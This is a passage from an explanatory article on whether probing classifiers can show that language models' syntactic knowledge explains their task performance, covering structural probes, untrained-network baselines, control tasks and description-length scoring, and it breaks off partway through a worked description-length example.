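# Can probing accuracy explain a language model's task performance? Syntactic knowledge, correlation and untrained baselines

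## What a probe measures and what it would take to explain performance

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train to predict a property of a text, such as the part of speech of each word or the grammatical structure of a sentence, from the internal states of a neural network. The network's weights stay fixed during this training. If the probe predicts the property well on new sentences, researchers conclude that the internal states carry information about it. Work of this kind on language goes back to 2015, and researchers have often used it to argue that a language model performs well on some task *because* of the linguistic knowledge the probe has found. Researchers disagree about whether a probe score can support that claim, partly because they treat several different claims as one.

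### Internal states and probes

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context. It first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then computes new vectors for every word, each layer working from the vectors one layer below. Each layer mixes in information about the surrounding words, so the vector for *bank* in a sentence about rivers becomes different from the one in a sentence about loans. These intermediate vectors are the model's internal states. In BERT-large, a 2018 Google model common in the probing literature, each has 1,024 numbers.

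Pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what each layer computes) until the network predicts words well across a very large body of text. GPT-style models predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT-style models fill in hidden words using the context on both sides. The network receives no parse trees or part-of-speech labels at this stage. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that adjusts the same weights further, using labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Probing also needs labelled examples, but it changes only the probe's weights.

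A probe measures how easily a given kind of classifier can extract information from a layer, and information can be present without being easy to extract. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks. A deeper layer cannot contain more information about the input image than the layers that feed it, yet in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Some of that fall may have come from the deeper probes having more features to work with.

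*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing with two functions. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $y$, with internal states $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. Probing accuracy therefore depends on $f$, the data used to train $f$, the choice of $g$, and the data labelled with $z$. Belinkov gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

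### The structural probe

A dependency parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. In *The chef who went to the store was out of food*, the subject *chef* attaches directly to *was*, while *store*, which is inside the clause about the chef, is four links from *was* despite being right next to it in the sentence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the best-known syntactic probe, uses this sentence to show why a word-predicting model might benefit from something like a tree. The sentence contains the string *the store was out of food*, but the chef is the one who has run out, and that affects which words are likely to come next.

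Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether these tree distances show up as geometric distances between a model's word vectors. The raw distances will not do, because the vectors encode a great deal besides syntax. Their probe is a single matrix $B$ that projects each word vector $h_i$, of length $m$, to a vector $Bh_i$ of length $k$, with $k$ no larger than $m$. The predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared length of the difference between their projections:

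$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$ by gradient descent so that these predictions match the distances $d_T$ in human-annotated trees, over all pairs of words in all training sentences $s$:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \right|$$

Dividing by the square of the sentence's length $|s|$ keeps long sentences, which have more pairs, from dominating. Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances because they fitted better in practice. Squared distances can fit a tree because, if each link has its own perpendicular direction of length one, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

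To get from distances back to a tree, one computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS, is the share of true links that this tree contains. Take *The dog chased a cat*, whose parse tree has four links: the–dog, dog–chased, chased–cat and a–cat. Suppose that a trained probe yields these distances (the predictions are invented for illustration):

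| Word pair | Distance in the parse tree | Predicted squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| the–dog | 1 | 0.8 |
| a–cat | 1 | 0.9 |
| dog–chased | 1 | 1.1 |
| chased–a | 2 | 1.3 |
| chased–cat | 1 | 1.6 |
| the–chased | 2 | 1.9 |
| dog–cat | 2 | 2.2 |
| dog–a | 3 | 2.7 |
| the–cat | 3 | 3.1 |
| the–a | 4 | 3.6 |

The procedure takes the shortest links in order and skips any that would close a loop. It takes the–dog, a–cat, dog–chased and chased–a, which connect all five words. The true link chased–cat comes later in the order and would close a loop, so the procedure skips it. Three of the four true links are in the tree, so the UUAS is 3/4, or 75%. The loss for the same sentence is 0.224. The errors in the table add up to 2.8, and each pair counts in both orders, so the total is 5.6, which is divided by 25. Most of the small errors in the table don't affect the UUAS, but placing chased–a ahead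 of chased–cat lowers it from 100% to 75%. The UUAS also doesn't measure whether *dog* depends on *chased* or the reverse.

On held-out newspaper sentences, Hewitt and Manning's probe reached a UUAS of 82.5 on the fifteenth layer of BERT-large and 77.0 on ELMo, an older recurrent model. Linking each word to its neighbour scored 48.9, and an ELMo-sized network with a randomly initialised layer scored 59.8, so scores below about 60 are weak evidence of learned syntax. Increasing $k$ beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gain, which suggests that the tree information occupies a small part of the 1,024 dimensions.

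Hewitt and Manning said that a deeper, more flexible probe would almost certainly parse better. They restricted theirs so that they could test a specific hypothesis about the geometry of the vectors. A model could fail that test and still encode a good deal of syntax in some other arrangement, so UUAS is not a good measure of how much grammar the model knows.

### What counts as performance

Researchers compare probing accuracy with downstream performance, the model's score on a task other than the probe's own. They measure downstream performance with grammatical judgements, fine-tuned benchmarks and plain word prediction, which differ in how directly they test syntax.

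Judgements come closest. A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one higher probability. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, generated 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs from templates written by linguists, covering agreement, reflexive pronouns, ellipsis, question formation and other parts of English grammar. They sort the sets into 12 phenomena; Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, count 13. Accuracy on a collection $D$ of pairs is

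$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \mathbb{1}\{\log P(S_{acc}) > \log P(S_{unacc})\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the inequality holds and zero otherwise. Guessing gives 50%. For a GPT-style model, $\log P(S)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the successive words. BERT-style models do not produce such a sum directly, so Agarwal and colleagues substitute a pseudo-log-likelihood, which hides each word in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words. In 2019 the best model that Warstadt and colleagues tested, GPT-2, scored 81.5%, against 88.6% for individual human judges.

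Minimal pairs need no extra training, so the score reflects the pre-trained model alone. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the BLiMP templates for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the second criticism, arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammatical contrast. That seems right, but it does not address the low structural diversity. A model can also prefer the correct sentence for the wrong reason. If *are numerous* is much more common than *is numerous*, a model may prefer *The cats are numerous* without using *the cats* to predict *are*.

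Fine-tuned benchmarks are further from what a probe measures. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines existing language-understanding tasks, some with little training data, to favour models that carry general linguistic knowledge from one task to another. Researchers fine-tune a model on each task and report its scores. One task, CoLA, asks for acceptability judgements on sentences from linguistics publications. Warstadt and colleagues point out that after fine-tuning, nobody can tell what the pre-trained network already encoded from what it learned from the labelled examples. For most of the other tasks, it is unclear how much syntax a good score requires. If a syntactic probe fails to predict GLUE scores, the reason may be that the tasks can be solved without parse trees.

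The third kind of score measures how well the model predicts words in ordinary text, usually as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word (lower is better). Perplexity depends on every aspect of language, not only syntax. When Warstadt and colleagues retrained two older models on growing samples of Wikipedia, average perplexity fell from 595 at 125,000 words or word pieces to 53 at 64 million. Grammatical accuracy did not improve uniformly as perplexity fell. In one of the two models, each doubling of the data raised accuracy on reflexive agreement by about six percentage points, but raised accuracy on island constraints, which limit where a question word can come from, by less than half a point.

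### Decodable, predictive, used

Someone who says that syntactic knowledge explains a model's performance may mean that a probe can decode syntax from the model's internal states, that the probe score predicts the task score, or that the model uses the syntax it encodes.

To show that a property is decodable from one set of internal states, researchers need a probe that predicts it well on held-out sentences. They also need comparisons showing that the accuracy does not come from the probe itself or from the bare architecture, which is why they also probe untrained networks. Decodability does not depend on any downstream score. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* says that a successful probe shows that the model encodes the property in a form this probe can extract, but leaves open the original question of whether the model has *learned* the property.

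Testing whether probing accuracy predicts task performance requires both scores for many models, or for many sentences within a model, because the claim is about how the scores vary together. Agarwal and colleagues ask a question of this kind: whether the attachment scores of syntactic probes predict a model's accuracy on minimal pairs. In this statistical sense, one score "explains" the other to the extent that it accounts for the other's variation. A confounder such as model size can produce this relationship even if the two scores have no direct link.

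The claim that a model uses a property is causal, so to test it researchers have to change how the model encodes the property, leave everything else as nearly intact as they can, and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from the internal states, measured the effect on word prediction, and found that high probing accuracy does not mean that the model relies on the property. Belinkov attributes this gap between probing accuracy and use to the procedure itself. Researchers train the model on its task, then train the probe on the model's internal states, and the original task is no longer involved when they score the probe.

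None of the three claims implies the others. A vector that identifies a word will often also reveal its part of speech, whether or not any later layer uses that information. A model might also rely on syntax in a form that a linear probe does not detect. If every model in a sample uses syntax heavily and encodes it about equally well, probe scores will hardly vary and so will not predict performance, even though damaging the encoding would hurt every model. A correlation across models, whether strong or missing, is therefore poor evidence about whether the models use syntax.

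None of these claims alone would explain why one model outperforms another. We would need evidence that both models use the syntax they encode, and that the difference in encoding is large enough, and of the right kind, to produce the difference in score.

### How much of the literature supports each claim

Most of the published evidence concerns decodability. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) systematically reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and extracted 3,074 results, with a cut-off of July 2025. In 85% of the 147 studies whose probing outcomes they examined, researchers reported recovering syntactic information, using probing alone or alongside other methods. That figure is the share of studies reporting success, not an average probing accuracy, and Graichen and colleagues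 add that publication bias may have inflated it. In the 56 studies that identified where in the network probe results were strongest, the middle layers came up most often.

Behavioural scores are easier to pool, at least on a shared benchmark. The models in the review average 72% on BLiMP, and the best model matches or beats the human score on 7 of 11 categories. Median accuracy exceeds 85% on every kind of agreement but falls below 75% on quantifiers, binding (which nouns a pronoun can refer to) and island constraints. Probing studies, by contrast, succeed about equally often whatever the phenomenon. Graichen and colleagues read this mismatch as a further sign that successful probing does not reliably measure how good a representation is or whether the model uses it. The comparison is coarse, because a study counts as a success whether the encoding it found was weak or strong. Even so, a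 success rate that is nearly flat across phenomena cannot explain why models handle agreement so much better than quantifiers.

There is much less evidence about whether models use the syntactic information that probes decode. Only 19% of the work in the review intervenes on a model, and the rest is observational. Probing has also become less common, with studies of BERT-style models dropping from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues tentatively connect this decline with Belinkov's critique. BERT and its variants supply 58% of all the results in the database, and studies of GPT-style models rarely use probing, so the evidence on decodable syntax comes largely from one older family of models.

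## Untrained and randomly initialised networks as baselines

Probes usually score well above chance even on networks that have learned nothing, as Hewitt and Manning's probe did on an ELMo-sized network with a random layer. A high score on a trained network is therefore not evidence of learning until researchers know how well the same kind of probe does on an untrained one. To get this baseline, they take a network with the same architecture, set some or all of its weights at random, and train a new probe on its internal states using the same labelled sentences. If the two probes score equally well, the result gives no reason to think that training taught the network anything about the property being probed. If the probe on the trained network scores higher, the difference is an estimate of what training added.

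In reservoir computing, a method older than probing, engineers keep a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only a final classifier. They have used it for speech recognition and time-series prediction.

### Why untrained networks score well

A probe can predict many syntactic labels from the words alone. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probes LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, for two kinds of label. Part-of-speech tags sort words into 45 classes, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Each of the 1,327 supertags describes how a word combines with the phrases around it, so the right sequence of supertags nearly determines the parse. Giving every word its most frequent tag yields 89.9% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.6% on supertags. A probe on an untrained embedding layer, where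 each word has one fixed random vector, scores almost the same (90.2% and 71.6%). The random vector identifies the word without encoding any grammar, and the probe memorises which tag goes with it.

Random layers above the embeddings do not destroy information about the input sentence. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that a GPT-style transformer with randomly drawn weights maps any two different texts to different final states, with probability one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a similar result for each layer of a transformer at initialisation. A powerful enough probe with enough labelled data could therefore extract from an untrained transformer's states anything it could extract from the sentence itself, including the parse tree. The proofs do not show how hard this would be. Comparison with an untrained baseline can only measure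 how much easier training made the extraction, for one kind of probe and one amount of data.

Random layers can even help a simple probe. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, explain this with Thomas Cover's 1965 result that a linear classifier is more likely to separate two classes of points after a nonlinear mapping into a space with more dimensions. For example, if 0 is in one class and −1 and 1 are in another, no single threshold separates them. A random layer computes features like $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. Their sum is zero for 0 and positive for the other two numbers, so a linear classifier with these features can separate the classes.

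Wieting and Kiela built three kinds of sentence encoder with random weights and trained only a linear classifier on top. The simplest kind multiplies each word's vector of 300 numbers by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then pools the results over the sentence. The classifier sorted questions by type with 81.5% accuracy using the original 300-number vectors and 88.8% using the random projections. Wieting and Kiela conclude that a fair baseline must have as many dimensions as the trained encoder it is compared with, since otherwise some of the encoder's lead will come from its size.

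Some "untrained" networks also contain trained parts. The random encoders in *No Training Required* read word vectors that other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) describes its own untrained encoders as random projections of such vectors. Trained word vectors already encode number and tense, which helps a probe a lot because sentences repeat much of their grammatical information. In 95.2% of the sentences that Conneau and colleagues used to test for the tense of the main verb, that tense was also the most common one in the sentence, so a probe could usually get the answer right without finding the main verb.

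### The gap depends on how much labelled data the probe gets

Zhang and Bowman trained their probes on all the available labelled sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1%. The trained network in the table below is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. Each figure is the probe's accuracy, in per cent, on the better of the network's two layers.

| Labels | Share of data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM | Gap |
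|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 3.2 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

The networks are the same in every row, so the gap between the trained and untrained ones must depend partly on how much data the probe is trained on. With a few hundred sentences, the untrained network does worse than the most-frequent-tag baseline, while the trained network loses little accuracy. Someone who saw only the results with all the data might conclude that training a network adds little information about parts of speech.

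Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of data, the probe was memorising which combinations of words go with which tags, since an untrained LSTM's state contains traces of the neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to name the word a fixed number of places before or after the current one, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. The untrained LSTMs beat every trained one. Trained networks evidently lose some information about nearby words, so their lead in tagging cannot come from retaining more of it. This is good evidence that trained networks encode something closer to grammatical categories. It also helps explain why later researchers turned to description length, which takes into account how much data a probe needs.

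An untrained network can also score higher than a trained one that has learned something useful. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTM autoencoders to reproduce their input sentence. With all the labelled data, one of these autoencoders reached 93.1% on parts of speech, slightly below the untrained network's 93.7%, but with 1% of the data it led by 82.3% to 74.5%.

The baseline also matters for claims about layers. In most of the trained models, part-of-speech tags were easier to decode from the first layer than from the second. The untrained LSTMs showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second. A researcher who looked only at trained networks might have attributed this difference between layers to training, when it comes from the architecture.

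### Choosing what to randomise

Researchers can randomise different parts of a network, and the right choice depends on the claim they want to test.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score for the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed random vector per word | Word identity | The network encodes more than the word itself |
| All weights random | Word identity and the architecture | Training made the property easier to extract somewhere in the network |
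| Trained embeddings, random layers | The architecture and the trained word vectors | The layers above the embeddings learned something relevant |
| Weights resampled to match the trained mean and variance | The architecture and the scale of the weights | The particular weights matter, beyond their overall size |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by that point | Later training added something |

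Training can greatly change the size of a network's weights, and size alone affects how vectors grow from layer to layer. Plain random initialisation does not control for this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, therefore resampled the weights, filling each matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, the resampled networks resembled the trained network more closely than the same architecture did at its original starting weights.

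*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds two options that need less compute, reinitialising a single block of layers or randomly rotating the internal states. A rotation leaves a linear probe's accuracy unchanged, so it can't serve as a baseline for linear decodability, but it is useful for testing claims that individual numbers in a vector have their own meaning.

The choice of baseline can change the result by tens of points. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) probed two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, the probe predicts one grammatical feature of a word in a sentence, such as its case, gender, number or tense. The probe is a small network with 50 hidden units, trained on 2,000 examples. No target word appears in both the training and test sets. Averaged over all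 tasks, the probe scored 90.4% on mBERT and 91.8% on XLM-RoBERTa. The table sets these scores against five comparisons from the same study.

| Comparison | Score (mBERT) | mBERT's lead | Score (XLM-RoBERTa) | XLM-RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 41.0 | 49.4 | 41.0 | 50.8 |
| All weights random | 67.0 | 23.4 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 16.9 | 74.7 | 17.1 |
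| Trained embedding layer by itself | 80 | 10 | 82.2 | 9.6 |
| Small network trained from scratch on the probing data | 85.0 | 5.4 | 85.0 | 6.8 |

A fully random model scores 67% on words that the probe has never seen, probably because these models split words into pieces and the probe nearly always reads the last piece, which often contains the grammatical ending. Even if every piece has a random vector, the probe can learn which endings go with which label. The random layers in the third row seem to lower accuracy, since a probe that reads the trained embeddings directly scores six or seven points higher. This baseline therefore understates how much information was already in the word vectors, and researchers who want to credit the upper layers should also probe the embedding layer.

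The last and most demanding comparison is with a small character-reading LSTM, which Acs and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 examples with no pre-training. It reached 85.0%, far above either random version of mBERT. Much of mBERT's lead over its random versions therefore comes from examples that a small network can learn to handle from the labelled examples alone.

Acs and colleagues chose not to use random models as their baseline because a probe on a random model may pick up only word-level cues, and so may reach its score differently from a probe on a trained model. They tested this by shuffling the words of each sentence, or hiding the two words before the target, the two after it, or both. The random models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, while the trained models' accuracy fell. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs got some help from context, since they beat the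 most frequent tag by almost 14 points on supertags, but only with tens of thousands of labelled sentences. That advantage disappeared with 1% of the data, which fits the result from 2,000 examples.

The warning matters most when the two scores are close, because the trained and random networks may still encode the property differently. The trained network might hold an abstract category that applies to new words and contexts, while the probe on the random network relies on a list of familiar words, and an ordinary test set might not reveal the difference. This seems a good reason to add the shuffling and hiding tests, but a weaker reason to drop the random baseline, which is still a useful measure of how accurate a probe can be using word-level cues.

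### Comparing with many random copies

Randomly initialised copies of a network differ from one another, so chance can mislead a researcher who tries only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test to account for this variation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions seemed to respond because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number.

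The researcher first probes the trained network and records its accuracy, $T_{\text{obs}}$. Then they make $B$ copies of the network with new random weights, train a new probe on each, and record the accuracies $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the copies that match or beat the trained network. The extra 1 on the top and bottom counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, it would be just one more draw from the same pool.

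The p-value therefore cannot be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, however far ahead the trained network is. The minimum is 0.25 with three copies, 0.048 with twenty (just under the usual threshold of 0.05) and 0.0099 with a hundred. With a hundred copies, the result stays below 0.05 if four of them match the trained network (5/101 = 0.0495) but not if five do (6/101 = 0.059). Testing every layer requires more copies. A simple correction for the twelve layers of BERT-base divides the threshold by twelve, to about 0.0042, and at least 239 copies are needed to reach it.

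*Dead Salmons* reports three experiments, each with 100 random copies. In the first, linear probes read BERT-base's average state over a film review and predicted whether the review was favourable. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Words like *awful* probably reveal most of the answer, and they remain detectable after averaging and after passing through random layers. In the second experiment, probes predicted part-of-speech tags using 500 sentences, and only the middle layers did better than the random copies. *Dead Salmons* cautions against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already available from the word vectors.

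In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location, and about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better. The baseline shows that most of the geography is in the word vectors, so the model's whole score can't be credited to a map that it builds up layer by layer.

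A small p-value can come with a small effect, because random copies tend to score almost the same. Zhang and Bowman tried two untrained LSTMs, and with all the data their best scores on parts of speech were 93.7% and 93.8%. A trained network that was half a point ahead would probably beat a hundred such copies. The test also covers only one trained network, and another training run with the same data might give a different score. Researchers need to report the size of the gap and ideally repeat the training as well as the randomising.

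### The same baseline for brain scores and sparse autoencoders

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, did repeat the training, in a study of brain activity. Language models' internal states can predict brain activity in people who are reading or listening, and this also works to some extent for models trained only on computer code. One explanation is that models learn something abstract from code that code shares with language. Parra trained 25 small GPT-2 models, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly and machine code, and made three more with random weights. A linear regression was then fitted for each model from its internal states to recorded brain responses, which is much like a probe with brain activity as the label.

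On one set of recordings, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.325 for the English models, 0.266 for the code models and 0.274 for the random models. Since the code models scored no higher than the random ones, their score is not good evidence for the idea about abstraction. On another set, the English models scored 0.122, the code models 0.069 and the random models 0.064. On two further sets, the English models had no significant lead over the code models, and on one of those the random models had the highest average of the three groups. Parra calls the random models a matched reference rather than a chance level. They already have a tokeniser fitted to text, attention, word positions and many random features, all of which the regression can use.

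Parra's study also shows how having few random copies makes it harder to reach statistical significance. On the first two sets, each of the five English models beat each of the three random ones. There are 56 ways to pick which three of eight models come last, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a rank test is 2/56, or 0.036. A t-test on the same difference, corrected for the twelve comparisons in the study, gave a p-value of 0.145. The English models' lead over the twenty code models was about the same size and easily significant.

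Random networks also complicate the evaluation of sparse autoencoders, a method that uses no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each internal state as a combination of a few features, chosen from many thousands that it learns. To test whether a feature means anything, researchers show a language model the passages where the feature is most active and ask it to describe the feature. They then measure how well a language model can use that description to predict where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues ran this test on trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the larger models, the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed even the information about which word it was.

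Heap and colleagues partly explain why an autoencoder finds so much in random layers. Suppose the input $x$ is a mixture of a few active features $z$, so that $x = Dz$ plus noise. A random layer multiplies $x$ by some matrix $W$, giving $Wx = (WD)z$ plus noise. The result is still a mixture of the same few features, but with different directions, which an autoencoder can find as easily as the original ones.

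The random and trained networks had different kinds of features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In random networks, most features in every layer responded to only one or a few words, such as *trainers* or *papers*. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers. The average score doesn't show this difference, because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and so gets a high score.

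Other measures separate trained and random networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the individual dimensions of three newer models, Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and random versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68. Of 175 concepts, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 did in the random version of Mistral. The paper attributes the random versions' above-chance scores to similarities between word vectors that pass through the random layers, which is again a word-level cue. The gaps between trained and random versions are wide, although the test used only one random copy of each model.

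### What beating the baseline establishes

When a probe is clearly more accurate on a trained network than on a suitable untrained one, training has made the property easier for that kind of probe to extract. If the untrained network is fully random, the improvement could come entirely from better word vectors. Using the trained embedding layer as the baseline rules this out, since any improvement over it must come from the layers above.

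As with any probe score, a lead over the baseline doesn't show that the model uses the property. The model might also use the property when there is no lead, because later layers might use information that was already present in the word vectors and to which training the middle layers added nothing.

The added information does not necessarily raise task scores either, and in one case in Wieting and Kiela's results it apparently did not. They compared their random encoders with two trained ones, SkipThought and InferSent. SkipThought was trained to predict neighbouring sentences in books, and InferSent was trained on sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. The first three rows of the table give accuracies, in per cent, on the syntactic tasks from Conneau and colleagues' probing set.

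| Measure | Best random encoder | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: have two adjacent words changed places? | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Probe: which phrases make up the sentence? | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| Probe: how deep is the parse tree? | 36.9 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| Average difference from the best random encoder on ten downstream tasks | – | +1.7 | −0.4 |

SkipThought beat every random encoder on these three probing tasks and on six of the other seven. On the downstream tasks, which include sentiment, paraphrase and entailment, it did slightly worse on average than the best random encoder. InferSent did better than SkipThought on eight of the ten downstream tasks and worse on eight of the ten probing tasks. Wieting and Kiela suggest that the downstream tasks mostly don't require the more intricate information that the probes detect. SkipThought used older word vectors than the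 random encoders did, and better ones might have raised its downstream scores, but it led on the probing tasks even with the older vectors.

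## Controls on the probe: random labels, description length and surface cues

A probe learns from labelled sentences, so part of its accuracy may come from memorising which label goes with which word, as it does on untrained networks. How much a probe can memorise depends on its design and on the layer it reads, and a comparison with an untrained network does not measure this directly. Researchers have therefore developed controls for the probe and for its test sentences.

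### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation by giving probes a control task unrelated to grammar. Each distinct word gets one random label and keeps it in every sentence. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew the labels from the 45 real tags in proportion to each tag's frequency, so *dog* might always be labelled a past-tense verb. They trained the same kind of probe on the same internal states for both the real task and the control task. To predict a random label, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and remember its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

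The table gives results for three probes on the first layer of ELMo. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights. The other two are neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gets 973 real tags right per 1,000 words, against the linear probe's 972, but it also gets 928 random labels right, against 712. It is therefore far less selective, and memorisation could easily account for its one extra correct tag. The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise, because a network with only ten hidden units has about 10,700 weights, fewer than the linear probe, and still memorises more. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way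 to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

For parse trees, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A network with 1,000 hidden units predicted 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the randomly assigned ones, so its selectivity was −0.7. Choosing among three rules is probably easier than parsing, which may explain part of this result.

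Selectivity can also distinguish layers with similar accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that read ELMo's trained word vectors. On random labels, it scored 65.2% and 75.7%, respectively. Word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so it is less likely to explain the probe's success there.

High selectivity alone does not show that a network has learned a property. The linear probe on the untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6, far above the 4.5 of the large probe on trained ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, therefore overstates what selectivity shows about learning when it takes a high score to mean that a network genuinely encodes the property. Researchers need an untrained baseline as well as a control task.

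Random labels are useful only if a probe could learn them by the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe might learn only where in the reasoning a state comes from. The paper therefore assigns random labels to positions instead of words. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count characters, argues that word-based control tasks do not apply to its probes because its task has no word-to-label mapping to memorise.

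### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a score that depends on how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's internal states for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit for $p = 0.5$ and almost zero for $p = 0.99$. Without a probe, each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels.

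Bob does not have a trained probe, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the online codelength:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} -\log_2 q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$$

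Here $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block and $B$ is the number of blocks. For each word $j$, $x_j$ is the internal state, $y_j$ is the label, and $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$ assigns to the label.

Take 800 words with four possible labels, and two networks, A and B (the costs are invented for illustration):

| Labels sent | Bits per label, network A | Bits per label, network B |
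|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 330 | 590 |

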